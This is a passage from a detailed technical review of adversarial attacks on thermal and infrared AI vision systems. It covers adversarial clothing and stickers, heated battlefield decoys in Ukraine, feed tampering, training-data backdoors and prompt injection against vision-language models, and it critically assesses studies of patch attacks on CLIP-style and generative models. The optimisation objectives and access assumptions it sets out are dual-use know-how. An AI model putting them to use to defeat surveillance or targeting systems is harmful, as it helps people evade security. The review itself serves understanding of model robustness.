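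A tracking system also has many frames in which to detect a person. If a detector missed a wearer in 80 per cent of frames and the misses were independent, the chance of missing the wearer in all of ten frames would be 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. Neighbouring frames are similar, so misses are likely to come in runs and the real chance is probably higher. None of these success rates measures the share of people who could cross a guarded yard without setting off an alarm. Posture also affects the success rate, which fell from 81 to 61 per cent when standing volunteers in the 2026 garment crossed their arms.

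### Why thermal patterns must be coarse

A perturbation added to an image file can give every pixel its own value. A physical pattern has to survive the camera first. The width of ground or clothing that one pixel covers is

*w* = 2 · *d* · tan(*θ*/2) / *N*

where *d* is the distance, *θ* the camera's angle of view and *N* the number of pixels across the image. Take the drone camera described earlier, with 640 pixels and a 45° lens, and an invented pattern of 10 cm squares, half of them at 34 °C and half at 24 °C. At 10 m a pixel covers 1.3 cm, so each square spans nearly eight pixels. At 80 m it spans one. At 160 m a pixel covers about four squares and records something close to their average, 29 °C, and the pattern has become a plain lukewarm surface.

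Resizing the image for the detector may remove further detail. Zhu, Hu and colleagues used YOLOv3 with inputs resized to 416 by 416 pixels, which would reduce the eight pixels to five. A camera with fewer pixels has the same effect. Li and colleagues used one with an image only 160 pixels wide and attribute the steep decline between 1 and 5 m to its resolution.

Heat also spreads within the pattern. The time conduction takes to even out temperature differences is proportional to the square of their spacing, so halving the spacing makes a pattern fade four times as fast unless something keeps heating and cooling it. In the display, heat leaks between neighbouring cells and blurs the edges. Li and colleagues penalised large differences between neighbours during the optimisation, which roughly halved their measure of heat transfer but lowered the simulated success rate from 60 to 57 per cent.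 Adding a penalty on power use lowered it to 48 per cent.

Emissivity does not spread, so a sticker keeps its sharp edge. Its contrast depends on the surroundings, though. By the equation for the thermal signal given earlier, two surfaces at the same temperature differ by

(*e*₁ − *e*₂) · (*B*(*T*) − *X*)

so the pattern fades when the radiation *X* arriving from the surroundings is close to what the surface would emit as an ideal radiator. This is consistent with the slightly lower success rate, 88 instead of 91 per cent, after the cars' engines had been off for an hour. Clothing has a similar problem in hot weather. Zhu, Huang and colleagues report that above about 30 °C the cold squares come close to the temperature of the body and no longer show clearly.

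In simulation, the 2022 clothing worked best at a moderate resolution, and small squares in the 2026 design did worse than larger ones. Both garments lose their effect beyond 7 or 8 m, probably not only because of camera resolution, since a good camera can still resolve large squares at that range. The 2026 pattern was optimised for cameras up to 5 m away, and including longer distances might have extended its range. But no optimisation would help much against a drone at 80 m, where a person seen from above is about five pixels wide. These garments are a more plausible threat to a camera at a doorway or fence than to aerial reconnaissance.

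### Heated decoys in Ukraine

Using decoys is easier than hiding real targets and requires no knowledge of any model. Both sides in Ukraine use full-scale dummies of vehicles, guns and soldiers, many thousands of them according to the BBC's *Inflatable tanks and flat-pack guns*. Some also imitate heat. A Russian firm, Rusbal, makes decoys that mimic the warmth of engines, and volunteers in Novosibirsk have made heated dummy soldiers to deceive Ukrainian thermal cameras. Forces News describes inflatable vehicles with a built-in heat source.

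The Irish Times (2023) reported on a Ukrainian workshop that counted a decoy as a success when the Russians destroyed it, and redesigned decoys that stood untouched for too long. One change made its model howitzers imitate the heat of guns that fire dozens of rounds a day. The search behind the thermal display similarly varied a design and kept what worked, but used confidence scores instead of enemy strikes to judge the results.

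The workshop head at Metinvest, a Ukrainian company, told The Wall Street Journal that about half of the 250 decoys it had supplied had been struck, in a report that Metinvest republished. Another maker told the BBC that Russia attacks his decoys, which cost $500 to $600, with Lancet drones costing about $35,000. A strike is decent evidence that a decoy fooled someone, but these figures come from the makers. They also don't separate the effect of heat from that of shape and setting. That would require comparing heated and unheated copies of the same decoy in similar positions, and the accounts cited here include no such comparison.

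A decoy's surroundings seem to matter a great deal. Ukrainian crews add wheel ruts, ammunition crates and toilets, and an officer told the BBC that a visiting commander had asked who ordered the guns to be deployed. The Modern War Institute at West Point describes teams that stay near dummy air-defence batteries, move the equipment and tend to it after strikes, which makes the Russians more confident that they have hit something real. Defense Express' *Russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* reported on 2 December 2026 that Russian troops were placing conspicuous dummy weapons near well-hidden real ones. This kind of decoy can work even on an observer who has doubts, because checking it takes time.

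In all these cases the fooled observer was human, or probably human. The Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, wrote in June 2025 that drones with machine vision could not yet distinguish targets independently and still relied on people. That has been changing, as Vezha's automatic target spotting shows, and forces have begun trying to deceive machines too. In November 2026 the Ukrainian news agency UNN reported that Russian forces were setting up false firing positions with mannequins to distract drones with machine vision. The report does not establish that these decoys worked.

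In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, Maurin (2026) argues that deception should target the whole automated chain of sensing and classification. Maurin is a veteran of the fighting at Pokrovsk and now runs a company that develops decoys. He calls the effect of deception on automated classifiers his proposal, "not an observed result". He also expects a new decoy to work best at first, because a system trained on confirmed examples will learn to label a known fake.

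There is slightly more evidence about automated observers in visible light. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that many computer-vision models had trouble recognising an aircraft with tyres on its wings, according to RFE/RL, the US-funded broadcaster. Russia's zebra-striped trucks are based on the same idea. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas explains in the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) that a model may not recognise a truck with a pattern absent from its training images. Neither source gives a measured error rate. The stripes would mostly disappear in a thermal image, like other painted patterns.

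### The sensor and the image file

An opponent who can see a camera can usually interfere with it. A strong source at a wavelength the camera records may saturate part of the picture, and someone within reach can cover the lens. Aircraft have long used flares and lasers against the infrared sensors in heat-seeking missiles. To disrupt a camera, an opponent needs to know its waveband but nothing about the model. Disruption tends to be conspicuous, because an operator who sees a white or blank picture knows that something is wrong. Shining something into the lens to make a model give a particular wrong answer would be much harder, and none of the thermal studies here attempted it.

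An opponent can also alter the image after capture, when distance and heat flow no longer limit the pattern. This requires access to the video link, the recorder or the archive, but the opponent can then change each pixel separately. Gong, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modality Perturbation Synergy Attack for Person Re-identification*, altered images in this way to attack models that match a person in an infrared image with the same person in a colour one by comparing the two images' embeddings. They looked for a single perturbation that moves an image's embedding away from those of the right person and towards those of others. They updated it on colour and infrared images in turn so that it would work on both.

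The attack disrupted matching on three public collections and transferred to other models. It was entirely digital and assumed that the attacker had a trained matching model and suitable images. Fielded systems may encrypt and authenticate their video, which would make breaking into the feed far harder than altering the images. An opponent who does break in may not need a perturbation, because replaying the previous night's footage of an empty yard would fool a detector, a VLM and a guard. A subtle perturbation is more useful when someone compares the image with another source, or when the file must still look genuine to a person who examines it later.

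### Training data and text

An opponent can also interfere before the model is trained. In a backdoor attack, the opponent adds a small mark and a false label or caption to some of the training images. The trained model behaves normally in tests but gives the false answer when the mark appears. Researchers have planted such backdoors in models for ordinary photographs. The opponent doesn't need the trained model's parameters, but must be able to alter the training data and later show the mark to the camera.

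An opponent may be able to contaminate the training data of infrared VLMs, although the thermal studies cited here did not test this. IRGPT's images came from 63 public collections, and software wrote many of the captions, so checking every pair would be laborious. Thermal training data are also scarce, so each bad example can have more influence. On a battlefield, an opponent might even contaminate the data by accident. If annotators mistake a heated dummy for a howitzer, the next model trained on that footage learns to identify such dummies as howitzers. Maurin expects correct labels to have the opposite effect.

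An opponent can try to attack a VLM through text, which a closed-set detector does not take as input. Along with the picture, a VLM may receive standing instructions, the operator's question, a map label or an intercepted message. An opponent who can write any of these can try to add a false claim or an instruction. This method, known as prompt injection, has worked against many general-purpose language models and takes no skill with images. Thermal displays also often include a temperature scale, a time or coordinates, which someone with access to the file could change. Painting words on a roof is less promising than it is against visible-light cameras, because the words would rarely show in a thermal image.

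A false message can mislead people even when no model is involved. In January 2025, Maurin's unit did not know who held a trench, so he made a fake radio call pretending to be in it. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed Russian soldiers, who had been listening in, coming out of a bunker to check. Their reaction showed the unit who held the trench. A VLM that receives intercepted messages alongside thermal video could be misled in the same way, and might then describe an ambiguous warm shape as the soldier mentioned on the radio.

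### What changes when the model answers in words

The attacks with clothing and car stickers all tried to make a detector miss something. With a generative VLM, an attacker can choose the error much more freely, by searching for a change *δ* that maximises

log *P*(chosen answer | image + *δ*, question)

where *P* is the probability that the model gives to the attacker's sentence. The sentence could report an empty road, a herd of deer or a fire in the wrong valley. Even an attack that merely disturbs the image features may produce a fluent false description, because the language model will usually complete a sentence whatever features it receives.

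A detector does the same task on every frame, but an operator may ask a VLM anything. This makes the attacker's task harder, because a change prepared for "Is anyone at the fence?" may fail on "How many warm objects are there?" An operator who asks several questions might also notice contradictory answers. But many operators will ask only one, and automated systems tend to repeat the same question.

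The two kinds of error also look different to a guard. If a detector misses an intruder, the warm shape remains on the screen without a box, and a guard who glances at it may still wonder what it is. A false VLM description, such as "two deer by the fence", gives the guard an explanation for the shape and less reason to look again.

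## What can a small patch do to an infrared vision-language model?

A small patch can make the vision-language model it was prepared on mislabel an infrared image nearly every time, but it usually fails on other models. Most of the evidence comes from three 2026 studies, of attacks called UCGP, InfraQR and QR-STT. Only UCGP was tested in front of a real thermal camera.

All three studies attack the same four CLIP-style classifiers: OpenAI CLIP, the original model by Radford and colleagues, and OpenCLIP, Meta-CLIP and EVA-CLIP, which other groups trained in similar ways. They also test generative VLMs such as LLaVA and BLIP-2, which date from 2023 or early 2024. None of the studies includes the newer general-purpose models that did best on thermal images, so the results may not hold for those.

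### Leaving the normal range for "person"

Hu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities*, designed the Universal Curved-Grid Patch (UCGP), a wearable pattern of connected curved lines. Every person in every picture wears the same pattern. While preparing it, the attacker can submit pictures to the model and see its answers and the embedding it computes for each picture, but cannot see the model's parameters.

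The researchers did not choose a wrong label for the model to give. They collected the embeddings of ordinary infrared pictures in which the model recognised a person, then calculated the average embedding and the main directions in which the others differ from it. People vary in pose, distance and clothing, so their embeddings spread widely in some directions and hardly at all in others. The patch earns a score for each picture:

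score = (distance from the average)² − (distance along the normal directions)²

Suppose an embedding had only three numbers, and that among pictures of people the first two varied a lot while the third always stayed near 0.1. A patch that changed the first number by 0.5 would score zero, because pictures of people already differ by that much. A patch that raised the third number from 0.1 to 0.6 would score 0.5², or 0.25. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but the search likewise favours patterns that move a picture's embedding outside the normal range for pictures of people, where it tends to be closer to another label.

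The search also includes a term that rewards patches for changing which pictures have similar embeddings, so that the embeddings of "person" pictures move relative to one another as well as shifting as a group. Another term keeps the patch small, with smooth edges and a brightness close to its surroundings. The researchers say they did not intend to make the patch invisible, and a guard looking at the screen would still see a person with an odd pattern on their clothing.

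An evolutionary search then tries many candidate patterns, keeps those with the best scores and recombines them. Before scoring a candidate, the software bends the pattern as cloth might and pastes it onto a person. It then shifts, turns, rescales and blurs the whole picture at random, adds noise and changes the brightness. A pattern that works only when it is flat and perfectly aligned gets a poor average score and drops out of the search.

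On 300 pictures of people, UCGP made OpenAI CLIP choose a label other than "person" 94.33 per cent of the time. The rates were 61.67 per cent for OpenCLIP, 48.00 for EVA-CLIP and 34.33 for Meta-CLIP. The researchers also adapted three earlier patterns designed for fooling infrared detectors or for similar physical attacks. The best of these reached 21 to 34 per cent, depending on the model.

Replacing the patch's curved lines with straight segments cut the attack's success rate on OpenAI CLIP from 94 to 7 per cent, and replacing them with randomly connected lines cut it to 5 per cent. Several of the published examples show a person labelled as a zebra or a giraffe, so the model may partly be mistaking the pattern for an animal's coat. That would fit the effect of the curves, but the researchers attribute the result to the shift in embeddings and say the patch does not need to imitate another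 object.

When the search could change every pixel of the patch freely, the success rate was only 30 per cent. This is probably because so many variables are hard to search by trial and error, since pixel-by-pixel patches can work very well when the attacker can calculate each pixel's effect. The same method also worked on other objects, with a new patch for each type, succeeding on 99 per cent of dogs, 61 per cent of cars and 56 per cent of bicycles.

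### In front of a real camera

Hu and colleagues filmed a person wearing the patch from 6.2 to 11.0 m away indoors and 7.8 to 12.6 m away outdoors, then tested three frames from each second of video. On average, the classifier failed to label the picture "person" in 70.76 per cent of the indoor frames and 73.96 per cent of the outdoor ones. The pattern worked fairly well on clothing even though they had not adjusted it after the digital tests.

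The videos in the supplementary material last about 80 to 90 seconds per scene. At three frames per second, that is roughly 240 to 270 frames, many of them nearly identical. The effective sample is therefore much smaller than the frame count, and too small to justify reporting results to two decimal places. The physical tests also used OpenAI CLIP, the most vulnerable of the four models and the one the patch was made for.

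The success rate was slightly higher outdoors, which is surprising because the camera was further away. The researchers suggest that a more complicated background gives the model other things to recognise. This points to a weakness in how they count success, because any label other than "person" qualifies. If a car stood behind the wearer and the model answered "car", the attack would count as successful even though there was a car in the picture. The success rate fell at the longest outdoor distances, where the patch covered fewer pixels.

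The published physical results do not include the same wearer without the patch or with a random cold pattern, so it is unclear how much of the 70 per cent is due to the design. In the earlier tests of clothing against detectors, squares in random positions also had a clear effect.

### On a model the attacker did not have

UCGP assumes an unusual kind of access. A company that offers a VLM over the internet normally returns text but not the image's embedding. Someone who runs an open model can see the embeddings, but can also see the parameters, which would allow a more efficient search. An attacker facing an unknown surveillance system would more likely have to rely on transfer from a surrogate model.

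The four success rates above do not cover that case, because each is for a different patch, tested on the model it was made on. Hu and colleagues also tried each patch on the other three models. The table gives the success rates, in per cent, for patches made using Infrared-COCO's synthetic pictures. The last column is calculated from their results.

| Patch made on | Tested on OpenAI CLIP | OpenCLIP | Meta-CLIP | EVA-CLIP | Average of the three other models |
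|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | 94.3 | 14.5 | 51.2 | 14.0 | 26.5 |
| OpenCLIP | 36.8 | 61.7 | 11.4 | 15.6 | 21.2 |
| Meta-CLIP | 9.4 | 9.9 | 34.3 | 12.3 | 10.6 |
| EVA-CLIP | 46.6 | 5.7 | 19.5 | 48.3 | 24.0 |

For the patch made on OpenAI CLIP, the paper reports an average success rate of 43.49 per cent across the models, but this includes 94.33 per cent on OpenAI CLIP itself, where no transfer took place. The average on the other models is about 27 per cent, mostly because of the 51 per cent on Meta-CLIP. On OpenCLIP and EVA-CLIP, the patch did worse than the best of the adapted earlier patterns, which reached 34 and 28 per cent respectively.

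The researchers repeated the experiment with patches made on four other image collections. Over all five collections, the patches succeeded about 60 per cent of the time on the model they were made on and 17 per cent on the others. The patches therefore transfer to some extent, since randomly connected lines fooled the models only 2 to 5 per cent of the time on the synthetic pictures. But an opponent whose patch was made on the wrong model would usually still be recognised as a person.

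In the table, the patch made on OpenAI CLIP fooled Meta-CLIP 51 per cent of the time, while the patch made on Meta-CLIP itself fooled it only 34 per cent. This is odd, because a search with direct access to a model should be able to find a pattern at least as good as one made on another model. The search on Meta-CLIP probably stopped well short of the best pattern, so the 34 per cent figure is a poor measure of how well that model resists attack.

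The pictures in Infrared-COCO are also synthetic, and Cao and colleagues have argued that such pictures miss characteristics of real infrared. Hu and colleagues partly addressed this by testing the patches on the four other collections, which contain images from real infrared cameras. The patch made on synthetic pictures with OpenAI CLIP fooled that model on 93 to 100 per cent of the real images. For patches made and tested on the same model, the average success rate fell from 62 per cent on synthetic pictures to 22 per cent on real ones for OpenCLIP, fell from 48 to 32 per cent for EVA-CLIP, and stayed at 34 per cent for Meta-CLIP.

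OpenAI CLIP's very high failure rates may be due as much to the model as to the patch. It failed on every picture in one collection of thermal driving scenes, whichever collection the patch came from. Testing a random pattern on the same scenes would show whether the model was simply fragile there, but the tests with straight and random lines used only synthetic pictures.

### A pattern at the edge of the picture

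A patch can work without touching the object the model is supposed to recognise. In *InfraQR*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) placed their patch at the edge of the picture, where it covered less than 3 per cent of the area. It looks roughly like a QR code, with squares in three corners, but a phone could not read it. The attack is entirely digital, so the attacker has to alter the image file, and each picture needs a new pattern.

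The method first tries a plain grey square at various places along the edge and chooses the place where it most reduces the similarity between the picture and its correct label. It then adjusts the pattern to minimise

(similarity to the correct label) − (similarity to the closest wrong label)

until the difference is negative and the wrong label wins. This requires white-box access to the classifier. The edge is a workable position because a CLIP-style model condenses the whole picture into one embedding, to which the corners also contribute.

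Li and colleagues tested their patch on 300 infrared pictures, ten from each of 30 categories. It cut OpenAI CLIP's accuracy from 98.67 to 0.70 per cent, OpenCLIP's from 96.00 to 3.64, and Meta-CLIP's from 96.67 to 10.81. EVA-CLIP's accuracy fell least, from 98.33 to 62.40. None of the three earlier patterns they adapted for comparison lowered any model's accuracy by more than 16 percentage points.

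These near-total failures occurred when the attacker had the exact classifier and the exact picture. The high accuracy before the attack is partly due to the choice of pictures. The researchers had a VLM select the pictures that best matched each category and then checked them by hand, so the classifiers started with clear examples. This makes the drop in accuracy more striking, but 98.67 per cent is not a fair estimate of accuracy on ordinary surveillance footage.

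Someone examining the file could notice the square. But thermal images often have a temperature scale, logo or time stamp near the edge, so an unfamiliar block there might attract less attention than one on a person's chest. Cropping or masking the margins would be a precaution, although it could also remove part of the scene.

### Choosing the wrong label

It is easier for an attacker to cause any wrong label than a particular one. In the earlier example of the lone walker, the similarities were 0.27 for "person", 0.25 for "vehicle" and 0.20 for "fire". To cause an error, the attacker only has to move "person" below "vehicle", a gap of 0.02. To get the answer "fire", the attacker has to move that label above both of the others. Lowering "person" by 0.04 and raising "fire" by 0.04 would not be enough, because "vehicle", at 0.25, would then score highest.

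A chosen error can also do more damage. If a camera system labels an intruder a frisbee, the operator has good reason to look at the picture, but may ignore the label "dog" because a dog at a fence is believable. An attacker who can produce the same label in frame after frame also avoids the flicker between unrelated labels that might reveal a fault. Chosen errors can also cause false alarms, for example by making the system label a harmless object as a threat.

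Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *QR-Structured Thermal Triggers for Targeted Semantic Attacks on Infrared Vision-Language Models*, tried to make models match pictures to the labels "dog", "car" or "bicycle". Their attack, QR-STT, adds a faint QR-like grid to the image file. Each small square of the grid slightly darkens or brightens the picture beneath it, or leaves it unchanged. The attack searches for a grid that makes the picture more similar to the chosen label than to any other, while limiting how much the picture changes. This search needs the model's similarity scores for the labels, but not its parameters. A service that returned only a sentence would not provide those scores.

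QR-STT produced the chosen label in 34.28 per cent of attempts on average, compared with 13.87 per cent for the best of the three adapted patterns. Its rates for the twelve combinations of model and label ranged from 25 to 43 per cent. With 30 possible labels, an attack that always caused an error but spread its errors evenly over the 29 wrong labels would produce the chosen one about 3.4 per cent of the time. Real errors are not spread evenly, but 34 per cent is still good evidence that the attack steers models towards the chosen label, although it missed that label about two times in three.

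A newer study suggests that more access could raise that rate considerably. In *InfraPatch*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried to make ten infrared-adapted models report a giraffe. Using white-box access, they optimised a grey patch for each picture, covering about 5 per cent of it. The attack succeeded in 86 to 100 per cent of the valid cases. Unoptimised grey patches never made any of the three models tested with them report a giraffe, so covering part of the picture does not by itself explain the result.

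For the classifiers, "valid" pictures were only those that each model had labelled correctly before the attack, which left between 132 and 180 of the 300 per model. All the pictures were synthetic infrared made from photographs, and the models evidently had trouble with them even without a patch. The comparison with QR-STT is also rough, because *InfraPatch* used a different target and its patch did not have to be faint.

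The patch in *InfraPatch* fooled the classifier OpenCLIP and two versions of LLaVA in every valid case. The LLaVA models had to answer the question "Is there a giraffe in the image?", and the patch changed every valid "no" to "yes". The patch may make the models detect a giraffe, or it may only make them answer "yes". Asking the same models about an elephant would help to separate the two explanations. The captions are better evidence because the model had to produce the word "giraffe" itself, which it did in 86 to 96 per cent of cases.

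### From wrong labels to wrong sentences

All three main studies also passed their altered pictures to generative VLMs and had a version of GPT-5 judge the results. UCGP lowered six models' scores by 15 to 20 points out of 100 for how well captions matched the picture, and by 16 to 23 points for answering questions correctly. LLaVA-1.5's caption score fell from 66 to 49. The sentences stayed fluent, but often named the wrong subject or action.

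These falls are much smaller than one would expect from a 94 per cent failure rate, perhaps because a caption describes the whole scene and a question may concern something other than the patched person. It is easier to explain why the models were affected at all, since four of the six use the same kind of image encoder as OpenAI CLIP and the other two use EVA-CLIP's. An attack on a shared encoder can affect a language model the attacker has never queried.

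The InfraQR results show why a lower caption score is weak evidence that an attack has worked. Li and colleagues scored each caption of an altered picture against the same model's caption of the original, which was set at 100. InfraQR lowered LLaVA-1.6's score by 33.0 points. One of the adapted patterns, made of hot and cold blocks, lowered it by 29.7, although the same kind of pattern had reduced OpenAI CLIP's accuracy by less than 2 points. Misclassification therefore cannot explain most of that fall. Pasting almost anything conspicuous into a picture can change its caption, and a caption that correctly mentioned a strange square would lose points for differing from the original.

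The question-answering results are more convincing. Li and colleagues made a new pattern for each question, using the question and its correct answer, and tested it on models they had not used to prepare it. The share of correct answers fell by 11 to 17 points, compared with 2 to 10 for the adapted patterns. InstructBLIP, for example, fell from 63.2 to 46.6 per cent, which is about 39 more wrong answers on a test of 236 questions. The attacker has to know what the operator will ask, which is plausible for an automated system that asks the same question about every frame.

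For QR-STT, the judge measured how much of the original meaning survived, so a low score shows that a caption changed but not that it moved towards the attacker's label. Chen and colleagues give examples of captions and answers that did move that way, but don't report how often this happened. Counting how often "dog" appeared in the captions, as in the giraffe experiment, would have tested the steering directly.

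The table compares the three attacks. The caption and answer figures are averages over six models, calculated from the published results. Figures in brackets are for the best adapted pattern. The studies use different scoring, so these figures are best compared within a column.

| | UCGP | InfraQR | QR-STT |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker sees | Embeddings and answers | All of a surrogate classifier | Similarity scores |
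| Reuse | One pattern for every picture | A new pattern for each picture | A new pattern for each picture and chosen label |
| Position | On the person | Edge of the picture | Wherever the search finds best |
| Error counted | Any label but "person" | Any wrong label | The chosen label |
| Effect on the four classifiers | 34 to 94% success | Accuracy falls by 36 to 98 points | 25 to 43% success |
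| Captions | Fall of 17.9 points (8.3) | Fall of 19.6 points (18.0) | 48.8% of meaning kept (52.3%) |
| Answers | Fall of 18.2 points (9.9) | Fall of 14.9 points (6.8) | 45.7% of meaning kept (53.5%) |
| Real camera | Yes, at 6 to 13 m | No | No |

UCGP is the only one of the three that a person could use without altering the image file. It also requires the least work during the attack, because the attacker prepares the pattern before the camera records anything. InfraQR and QR-STT are mainly relevant to someone who already controls the video feed or the archive.

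### Fooling two cameras at once

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Visible-Infrared VLMs*, tested whether one patch could fool a model on both visible and infrared images. Such a patch would undermine what seems a natural safeguard, checking a thermal camera against a visible-light one. Their CFGPatch has the same outline in both images, built from curved triangles inside larger ones, but its texture is coloured in the visible image and grey in the infrared one. An attack counts as a success only if the model mislabels both images.

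The search concentrates on whichever picture is harder to fool, to avoid producing a patch that works on only one. CFGPatch fooled the four classifiers on both pictures in 68 to 77 per cent of cases. The better of two earlier designs, both made for detectors, did so in 25 to 36 per cent. CFGPatch fooled OpenAI CLIP on the visible picture in 69.5 per cent of cases and on both pictures in 67.8 per cent, so when the model misread the visible picture, it almost always misread the infrared one too.

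This is a warning for systems that rely on two cameras, but the experiment made the attacker's task easier than it would be outdoors. The infrared pictures were converted from the visible ones, so they contained no independent information about heat. The researchers also chose the two textures freely and added them digitally. A real patch would have to carry a colour pattern and a thermal pattern on the same surface, and both would have to work despite changes in angle, sunlight and temperature. The study gave each picture to a classifier separately and did not test a model such as Thermo-VL, which combines the two before answering.

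Even a simple random search using the same family of shapes fooled both sides in 54 to 65 per cent of cases. The shape and textures therefore seem to account for much of the attack's success, even without careful optimisation. These classifiers may also be easily disturbed on converted pictures, and tests on real pairs of photographs and thermal images would help to settle this.

### Who has checked the results

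The UCGP, InfraQR and QR-STT papers share several authors. Two of them, Chengyin Hu and Jiahuan Long, also co-wrote the CFGPatch and InfraPatch papers. The five papers use many of the same models and methods, so a mistake in the shared approach could affect all of them. Agreement between them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between separate laboratories would be.

Hu also helped develop some of the attacks used for comparison, namely the earlier grid and curve patterns in several of the tables. Another group developed the pattern of hot and cold blocks. The researchers adapted all of these patterns to tasks they were not designed for, and some of the new attacks had more access to the model. *InfraPatch*, for instance, used the model's parameters to create its new patch but relied on trial and error for the adapted patterns. A large lead over these patterns shows that old attacks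 on detectors do not transfer easily to VLMs, but it is weaker evidence of how the new attacks would compare with other methods designed for the same purpose.

No other group appears to have repeated any of these experiments. Promptfoo, a security company, describes UCGP in its catalogue of model vulnerabilities, under the entry *Physical Infrared Semantic Disruption*, but does not claim to have reproduced it. *AirflowAttack* (2026), which attacks models for infrared remote sensing, mentions physical patches against infrared VLMs as related work but develops a different kind of perturbation.

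## What did the attack on infrared remote-sensing models show?

The patch experiments mostly used pictures taken near ground level, whereas reconnaissance drones and satellites take them from above. *AirflowAttack* presents what its researchers believe is the first attack on VLMs for infrared images taken from above. A single pattern, shaped like drifting warm air, changed the answers of five CLIP-style models for about half the pictures. However, much simpler disturbances harmed the generative VLMs about as much as this pattern did. The pictures were also almost certainly ordinary aerial photographs altered by software to look infrared.

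### One pattern for every picture

The attack is universal: the attacker applies the same pattern to every image, with no new computation for each frame. The attacker prepares the pattern on a surrogate model, without querying the target models. Like InfraQR and QR-STT, the attack requires a way to alter the video feed or the stored files.

The search starts from a fixed template, a simulated field of warmer and cooler swirls, and adds a smooth correction to it. It adjusts the correction to minimise

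*w*₁ · (confidence under attack / confidence before) + *w*₂ · (1 − correlation with the template)

where the confidence is the probability that the surrogate gives to the label it first chose, and *w*₁ and *w*₂ set the importance of the two aims. In one published example, the probability of "beach" fell from 0.50 to 0.11, a ratio of 0.22. "Beach" still scored highest, so this picture does not count as a success. The correlation is 1 if the light and dark areas of the pattern match those of the template exactly.

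The second aim makes almost no difference to how well the attack works. In a test on 416 pictures, the pattern changed 47.9 per cent of the surrogate's answers with the airflow term and 48.0 per cent without it. The swirl template alone, before any optimisation, changed 38.5 per cent. Most of the effect comes from the template, and optimisation adds about nine percentage points. The tests did not include plain random noise, which would have helped to show whether the shape of the pattern matters.

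The perturbation budget lets the attack change each pixel by up to 100 levels on the scale of 0 to 255, which would be nearly 16 degrees in a thermal picture whose grey levels span 40 degrees. The pattern's average change is 3.4 levels, or about half a degree, and its peak is 87.6 levels, or about 14 degrees. With a budget of 20, the attack changed 12.9 per cent of answers on average across the five models, compared with 42.2 per cent at 100 on the same 416 pictures.

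The paper gives two conflicting descriptions of the experiment, so anyone repeating it would have to choose between them. Minimising the formula in the main text would make each picture match its correct caption better, which is the opposite of the attack's aim. The appendix has the workable version above, but with different weights and a different learning rate.

### Pictures without heat

The pictures come from five public collections of captioned remote-sensing images (NWPU-Captions, RSICD, RSITMD, RS5M and SkyScript). The researchers say they kept a picture only if its file name or metadata marked it as infrared and nothing marked it as a colour image. That would yield infrared pictures only if the collections contained some, either thermal images or near-infrared composites, which show near-infrared light as a visible colour.

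RSICD, RSITMD and RS5M appear to contain few infrared images, if any. A survey, *Data-Driven Vision-Language Models for Remote Sensing* (2026), lists all three as colour datasets. The RSICD images come from Google Earth and three Chinese online map services, according to *RS-MoE* (2024). RS5M is less uniform because its makers filtered it out of general image collections, according to *LHRS-Bot* (2024). It may therefore include a few infrared images, but not enough for a test set of 10,000.

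The infrared images in *AirflowAttack* were almost certainly generated from visible-light images. *MonoIR-RS* (Han, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which shares five authors with *AirflowAttack*, describes a dataset drawn from the same five collections. Both datasets have 48,616 captioned images for training, 416 for validation and 10,000 for testing. The number of test images from each collection also matches, from 8,138 for RS5M down to 87 for RSITMD. *MonoIR-RS* states that the collections contain only visible-light images and that the infrared versions were made with DiffV2IR, an image generator that turns photographs into infrared-looking images. The file-name filter in *AirflowAttack* probably just separated these converted images from their colour originals.

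The size of the final test set has two explanations. *AirflowAttack* uses 9,720 of the 10,000 pictures and says these are the ones with a scene label. Han and colleagues also arrive at 9,720, but by removing 280 pictures with "rgb" in their file paths.

The converted pictures resemble thermal images more than a plain grey version of the photograph would, but they still differ measurably from real ones. In *FusionRS*, a related dataset built with the same generator, Han, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared 200 converted pictures with 200 from a thermal camera on a drone. The average brightness was nearly the same, but contrast, sharpness and several other properties differed by 0.9 to 2.0 standard deviations. The researchers call the converted pictures infrared-style data, "not physical thermal ground truth".

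The temperatures in these pictures, as in Infrared-COCO, are only guesses, which undermines a central part of the argument for the attack. The researchers reason that the pixels of a thermal image encode temperature, so a disturbance shaped like warm air exploits what infrared models have learned about heat. The experiment can still show how models react to disturbed grey aerial pictures, but not how they interpret temperatures.

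### Changed answers and wrong answers

The five CLIP-style models are OpenCLIP, two sizes of OpenAI CLIP, and two models trained on aerial and satellite pictures, RemoteCLIP and GeoRSCLIP. Each had to choose a scene label, such as "beach" or "farmland", while the six generative VLMs had to name the scene in words. For comparison, the researchers simulated four simple disturbances without optimising them against any model: turbulence that makes parts of the picture shift and flicker, stripes from a faulty sensor, smooth hot and cold blocks, and slow sensor drift.

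The table gives pixel change as a share of the full range of pixel values, using the cases that an AI judge graded. The averages for the six VLMs are calculated from the published scores.

| Disturbance | Mean pixel change | Answers changed, five CLIP-style models | Scene accuracy, Qwen2.5-VL | Scene accuracy, average of six VLMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 35.2% | 25.4% |
| Airflow pattern | 1.7% | 48.5% | 21.8% | 18.1% |
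| Turbulence | 4.2% | 33.6% | 21.6% | 18.0% |
| Stripes | 7.5% | 37.0% | 20.9% | 19.4% |
| Hot and cold blocks | 8.5% | 29.2% | 21.8% | 20.2% |
| Sensor drift | 7.5% | 27.7% | 22.0% | 19.8% |

On the CLIP-style models, the airflow pattern clearly did best, and it changed the pictures least on average. Its average success rate was 48.5 per cent across all five models, including the surrogate, and 47 per cent across the other four. It transferred much better than the infrared patches did.

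However, the attack may have transferred to these models more easily than it would to others. Han and colleagues fine-tuned the same five CLIP-style models and the same six VLMs on their training set. If the attack targeted those fine-tuned versions, which seems likely, the surrogate and its targets learned about infrared-style pictures from the same examples. Four of the five CLIP-style models also have image encoders of the same size. On the fifth, the larger OpenAI CLIP, the pattern changed 38.3 per cent of answers and simulated turbulence changed 36.9 per cent. The attack has not been tested on a model that someone else trained on different infrared images.

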